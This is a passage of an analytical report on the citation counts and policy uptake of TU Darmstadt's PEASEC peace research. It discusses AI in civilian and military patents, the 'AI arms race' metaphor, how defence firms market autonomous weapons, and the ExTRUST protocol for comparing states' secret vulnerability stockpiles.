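An article's age strongly affects its citation count. By spring 2026, the review of social media in emergencies had been in print for about eight years. *The CCW Debate and Its Implications for VSD* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2020), an article on human control of autonomous weapons, had been out for a little over five years, and the 2022 article by Schmid and colleagues on AI in civilian and military research for four. PEASEC's article on the "AI arms race" metaphor was about a year old. If all four collected citations at the same yearly rate, the review would have about twice as many as the 2022 article and eight times as many as the newest one. Citations per year are a fairer measure, but they still put a new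 article at a disadvantage, because papers that cite it take time to write and review.

Citation counts also depend on the size of the field. Thousands of researchers classify text, while only a few groups study arms control with the methods of computer science. A paper with twenty citations could be well known among those few groups but go unnoticed in text classification. It therefore makes sense to compare a peace paper with other articles from the same journal and year.

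Comparing a handful of peace papers with Reuter's ten most cited papers would also be misleading. The ten would be chosen for their citations and the peace papers for their subject, so the peace papers would look weak even if the two fields were equally well cited on average. Calculating each field's share of citations properly would require sorting every paper in the record by subject, including the many crisis papers that hardly anyone cites.

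Schmid and colleagues met a similar limit when they used patent citations to trace whether AI moves between civilian and military technology. Among 2,438 citations, they found none that linked an AI patent to a weapons patent. They did not conclude that no knowledge moves between the two, because it can also spread without patents, so they also read 13 documents from a German research institute that does both civilian and military work. Citation counts for peace research have the same limit, since a diplomat or ministry official can use a paper without writing anything that Google Scholar would count.

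## Use of the peace research in computer science and policy

Most of the known uptake of PEASEC's peace research outside the group consists of invitations to speak and memberships. Outsiders can also cite a group's papers, use its methods or findings in their own work, or change a rule or practice because of them. Research groups tend to report all of these as "impact", although changing a government rule can take far more effort than issuing an invitation.

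### The programme and the dual-use project

With its programme for "IT peace research", PEASEC wants computer scientists to study how software and networks contribute to weapons, as physicists, chemists and biologists have long done for their own fields.

Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) acknowledge a weak point in the comparison in *Creative Uses of IT*, a chapter on dual-use. Software is a general-purpose technology and rarely harms anyone directly, so some scholars reject the dual-use label for it. The label is also difficult to apply in export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among states on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added software that breaks into computers to its controls. Security companies objected that the vague definition could also cover their defensive tools, and the rules now exempt some of these.

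From 2019 to 2021, Reuter and Thea Riebe worked with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann on ways to assess such risks while software is still in development. According to TU Darmstadt's *IT Research of Concern*, they started from the life sciences category of "dual-use research of concern", which covers research with a clear benefit that someone could easily misuse to do great harm. They looked for similar warning signs in AI, cybersecurity and the analysis of social media and other open sources. They also adapted value-sensitive design, a method in which developers ask which values a product should serve, find where they conflict and adjust the design.

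Any such assessment is difficult to time, because a design is easy to change early on, when nobody knows how people will use it, and hard to change later, when its uses are clear. The project did not solve this problem, and its publications are mostly case studies and overviews, not a procedure that a software team could follow. TU Darmstadt credits it with helping to win two later grants, one for CYWARN, a project on monitoring cyber threats, and one for a research centre, shared by five institutes in Hesse, that studies political violence. The grants show that reviewers liked the work, but they are not evidence that any developer has used it.

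### AI in weapons, in marketing and in strategy papers

The project's best-known product is probably the patent study by Schmid and colleagues, which found no citation linking an AI patent to a weapons patent. The sample covered 5,365 patents from EU countries between January 2008 and June 2018, of which 724 cited another patent. A second analysis sorted German patents by company, because a defence firm can also file a civilian patent. It found only one pair of defence companies linked by an AI patent, with Airbus citing Lockheed Martin. Rheinmetall cited its own patents 231 times.

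This is better evidence about patents than about AI in weapons. The researchers counted only one patent class as AI, so an AI component filed under robotics or aviation would not appear, and they acknowledge that states and firms can keep military inventions secret. The sample also ends before most of the recent growth in AI. They recommend looking for transfers between companies and research institutes instead. In the 13 documents they read from one such institute, military projects emphasized robustness and accuracy more, while civilian projects placed more emphasis on whether people can understand the system's reasoning. They suggest that the EU's guidelines on trustworthy AI should allow for such differences, though 13 documents from one institute are weak evidence for that.

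In 2025, Riebe, Anja-Liisa Gonsior, Lilian Reichert and Reuter studied how twenty defence firms market autonomous weapons. Much of the argument in UN talks on these weapons is about "meaningful human control", which Riebe and colleagues had already examined in their 2020 article. According to the abstract in PEASEC's review of 2025, the firms present autonomy as a military advantage, describe a future role for humans in war, and promote human-machine teams. The researchers conclude that the firms are adapting their language to rules they expect, and that without specifications and a way to verify them, nothing indicates that the promised control will be meaningful. Marketing is good evidence of how firms want buyers and regulators to see a weapon, though not of how the weapon works. A diplomat drafting a definition could use this result directly.

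*Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, also from 2025, is about how governments describe competition in AI. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) summarise it in German in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*. With Daniel Lambach, they had analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the US and the EU. They argue that "arms race" is the wrong term and propose "geopolitical innovation race", for four reasons:

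- in an arms race one side's gain is the other's loss, but in AI both can gain from cooperation;
- the competitors are networks of companies, universities and agencies, not just states;
- governments want economic growth and status as well as security;
- the papers mostly treat AI as a key technology for the economy and society, and only occasionally as a weapon.

The researchers recommend strengthening international standards, talking about rivalry in less nationalist terms, and dropping the arms race metaphor, which they say oversimplifies and could encourage escalation. Their case against the metaphor is reasonable, but the evidence for cooperation is weaker. They note that all three governments play down their cross-border links. The strategy papers quoted in the summary date from 2017 to 2021, and according to a footnote, the US government and industry have moved closer together since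 2025. Strategy papers also show how governments want others to see the race, which may differ from how they behave in it.

### ExTRUST, or how to compare secrets

The most technical of the peace papers deals with software flaws that governments keep secret. Intelligence services and armed forces collect these flaws, along with exploits (methods of attack that use them), to break into other countries' systems. The manufacturer cannot fix a flaw it does not know about, so the collecting state's own hospitals and companies are also at risk. Two rival states may well hold the same flaw, but neither can ask the other without revealing something about its own collection.

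Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023), in *ExTRUST*, designed a way for states to find the flaws they have in common and keep the rest secret. For two states, it would work like this:

1. Each state describes every flaw in a fixed format: the type of weakness, the affected product and the name of the faulty function in the code. It then converts the description into a hash, a string of fixed length that does not reveal the description.
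2. The states jointly work out the size of the larger stockpile. The state with fewer flaws fills up its list with random dummy entries.
3. For each entry, a state adds two secret keys of its own, one meaning "match" and the other "no match".
4. Their computers compare the lists using multi-party computation, a technique for calculating a result from several secret inputs without showing any participant the others' inputs. The output for each entry is one of its two keys. Both states see the keys, but only the state that chose them knows what they mean.
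5. Each state now knows which of its flaws the other also holds, and can decide whether to report them to the manufacturer.

If one state held 80 flaws and the other 50, with ten in common, both would learn which ten they were, and neither would see a description of the other's remaining flaws. With only two states taking part, the state with 50 would also learn from the second step that its rival had 80, unless the rival had padded its list first. With three or more states, no state learns whose list is the longest or which of the other states holds a matching flaw.

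Hashes alone would not be safe enough. In the researchers' first prototype, every state kept a copy of a shared blockchain ledger of hashes. Any state could have guessed likely descriptions, hashed them and searched its own copy for matches without the others noticing. Multi-party computation prevents this private search, but a state can no longer check for matches whenever it likes, because the others have to take part. The researchers call this a weak limitation. It could matter more than that, since a state could block the whole process by not taking part.

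They estimated the running time with a stand-in calculation of the same size, on five servers. The table gives the results in minutes.

| Maximum flaws per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

Speed is not the main obstacle. Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the time the check takes, but states run it only once a week, so even eight hours would be acceptable.

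A bigger problem is that two experts who find the same flaw have to describe it identically, or the system misses the match. Reinhold and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether experts would. A state could also lie by entering a flaw that it only suspects, and a match would confirm the guess. The researchers discuss this trick for the prototype, and multi-party computation does not rule it out, because it protects inputs without checking whether states entered them honestly.

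The design also depends on what states do after a match. Reinhold and colleagues assume that a shared flaw is a good candidate for disclosure because a rival that knows about it may already have protected itself. But the design leaves that choice to each government, which could instead quietly protect its own systems and keep using the flaw against third countries.

No states are known to have tried ExTRUST. Reinhold and colleagues name such a trial as future work and also suggest using ExTRUST in bug bounty programmes, which pay people who report flaws. TU Darmstadt's *Arms Control in Cyberspace* reports that the ExTRUST paper won the 2022 collaboration award of CROSSING, the Darmstadt research centre that funded it. The award recognises joint work with the university's cryptographers, but is not evidence that anyone outside has used the result. It is PEASEC's second in-house prize, alongside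 the one from emergenCITY.

### Uptake in computer science

The clearest reuse of these methods is within PEASEC. The patent study classifies companies as civilian or military using a method from an earlier PEASEC study, which used LinkedIn profiles to trace how expertise moves between the two sectors. ExTRUST's format for describing flaws builds on earlier work by Philipp Kuehn, one of its authors. It is unknown whether any outside group has adopted either method. A paper that tested the format on new flaws would be much stronger evidence of adoption than one that cited ExTRUST in its introduction.

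Teaching is a more likely route for the peace research to reach computer scientists. Reuter's textbook, *Information Technology for Peace and Security*, was published in 2019, with a second edition in 2024. It covers cyber war, arms control in cyberspace and dual-use, and the new edition has a chapter on AI and cyber weapons. A second edition suggests some demand, but it is not known how many courses at other universities use the book. The research also has a place in the curriculum at PEASEC's own university, TU Darmstadt, where the bachelor's degree in computer science includes a compulsory course called "Computer Science and Society". This course can reach students who would never choose a course on peace.

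TU Darmstadt's rule against military research and the procedure for applying it are older than PEASEC, so they did not result from the group's work. The university adopted its Civil Clause, a commitment to research with peaceful aims and civilian purposes, in 2012 and agreed on the procedure in 2014. According to Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, researchers answer eight questions, including what the project is for, whether the funder has military ties and whether military secrecy could delay publication. The ethics committee gives a recommendation on doubtful cases. PEASEC teaches and writes about this procedure.

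The Science Peace Security conferences bring together technical peace researchers from different disciplines. Reuter, Altmann and colleagues (2019) edited the proceedings of the first PEASEC-era meeting, *Science Peace Security ’19*. In one of the papers, M. Schulze sketched an international process for deciding which software flaws states should disclose. ExTRUST, a technical design from PEASEC, cites this paper for the idea that a body such as the UN could lead the process. The citation shows that policy research informed PEASEC's work, but it is not evidence of PEASEC's influence on others.

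### Uptake in policy

PEASEC belongs to the EU's network of research institutes on non-proliferation. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's entry for PEASEC, *Science and Technology for Peace and Security*, lists four researchers and specialities such as dual-use and confidence-building measures between states. Officials could use the entry to find a computer scientist who knows arms control, but it does not show whether any have done so.

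The strongest link to a ministry is CNTR, a cluster for arms control research founded in 2023. *Neue Technologien verstehen und Rüstungskontrolle stärken*, from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), describes it as a joint effort of PRIF, TU Darmstadt and the University of Giessen, with Reuter as a partner. The Federal Foreign Office is funding the cluster for four years, and its tasks include recommending ways to strengthen arms control, according to PRIF's *Research Alliance CNTR Goes Online*. A shorter version of the article on the AI race appeared in the *CNTR Monitor*, the cluster's yearly report for readers outside research. The ministry therefore funds a publication that carries PEASEC's advice, but it is not known whether the ministry has followed that advice.

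The AI race article has also had some public attention. In a post named after the article, *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, PEASEC reported over 1,000 views in the first weeks and mentions in news outlets such as *The Conversation*. The phrase "geopolitical innovation race" also appears in a 2025 post on automated border surveillance from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law, but Schmid wrote that post, so it does not show that others have adopted the phrase.

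Similar arguments are not evidence of influence either. Späth's (2026) policy analysis *The Great AI Game*, published in July for the institute oiip in cooperation with a defence ministry, is subtitled "The Race That Isn't One". That sounds close to PEASEC's view, but other scholars had criticised talk of an AI race since at least 2018, and Schmid and colleagues cite several of them. Only a reference to PEASEC's article, or a distinctive idea from it, would show a connection.

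Policy documents that might cite PEASEC include Bundestag and German ministry papers, reports by the IT security agency BSI and the civil protection office BBK, EU documents, publications by the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, and states' submissions to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. No such citation is known, though some may exist. PEASEC has written directly for a policy audience at least once, in an evidence review for the European Commission published in 2025.

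Policy is moving away from the separation of civilian and military research that members of the group have argued for. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) defends this separation and includes a section Riebe co-wrote with the physicist Jürgen Altmann. It describes a January 2024 white paper in which the European Commission called for more research with both civilian and military aims, and a March 2024 paper in which the German research ministry proposed incentives for cooperation between civilian and military research. An expert commission advising the German government proposed ending the separation. Supporters of the separation may have slowed or softened these changes, but they have not stopped them.

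### Authorities as partners

PEASEC's work with public authorities is closer to daily practice than most of its peace research and is easily counted as policy influence. Examples include the award-winning study of emergency response teams and a 2025 study by Julian Bäumler, Riebe, Kaufhold and Reuter of Germany's reporting centres for online hate speech. The centres are non-profit organisations that pass criminal posts to law enforcement, ask platforms to delete content and advise victims.

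In 15 interviews with staff, the researchers found that most centres work in a similar way but differ in how they search for posts, judge them and use automation. Staff described borderline cases, psychological strain, repetitive manual work and conflicts with other organisations' goals. The study ends with nine suggestions for supporting technology, including better ways to gather and report posts and systems for handling cases.

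In both studies, the organisations were partners as well as research subjects. This probably made the results more realistic, and it gives the organisations a reason to read them. But when they tried out a prototype or gave an interview, they were helping to produce the research. They would be using it if a reporting centre adopted one of the nine suggestions, or if a response team kept the dashboard running after the project. Police would benefit indirectly if the centres sent them better reports. PEASEC also presented its research at a BBK conference in Bonn and at RightsCon, a digital rights conference, in Taipei in 2025, and these talks belong in the same category as the invitations.

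### Why uptake is slow

One explanation is that the field is very small. Germany's Council of Science and Humanities, which advises the federal and state governments, noted that technical peace research has few chairs and recommended strengthening it. *Natural science and technical peace and conflict studies*, an article assessing the Council's recommendations, argues that the field is becoming more important as arms control treaties end and new technologies raise new questions. TU Dortmund's *Research Projects in Germany* lists one research association and five groups or centres. PEASEC is the only one listed in a computer science department.

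Because the field has so few groups, few people build on each other's work, and those who do often know each other. Altmann co-edited the 2019 proceedings with Reuter before writing with Riebe. Malte Göttsche, another editor, was due to take up a new chair in natural science peace research at TU Darmstadt in June 2024, according to the university's *Research for nuclear arms control*. A citation from another group in this field may therefore come from a colleague or former co-author.

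The new chair is a change in practice. Christopher Daase, who leads CNTR, said in a press release carried by idw, a German science news service, that the chair and the cluster were helping to carry out the Council's recommendations, so the chair resulted from the Council's advice rather than PEASEC's findings. Its subject is nuclear arms control, so it adds a professor to the field but does little about the shortage in computer science.

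Supporters of such research can reply that it informs debate over decades, and that a paper from 2023 has had little time to affect a treaty. TU Darmstadt's own history supports this view, since the university first committed itself to non-military research in 1973 but did not adopt the Civil Clause until 2012 or agree on how to apply it until 2014. ExTRUST would take even longer to adopt, because rival governments would have to agree to use it when tensions make them secretive.

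But this reply could excuse any paper that nobody ever uses. Some progress should be visible long before a treaty, and in ExTRUST's case it would be easy to look for. The researchers could, without any government's permission, ask security experts in different countries to independently describe the same set of published flaws, then count how many descriptions match.
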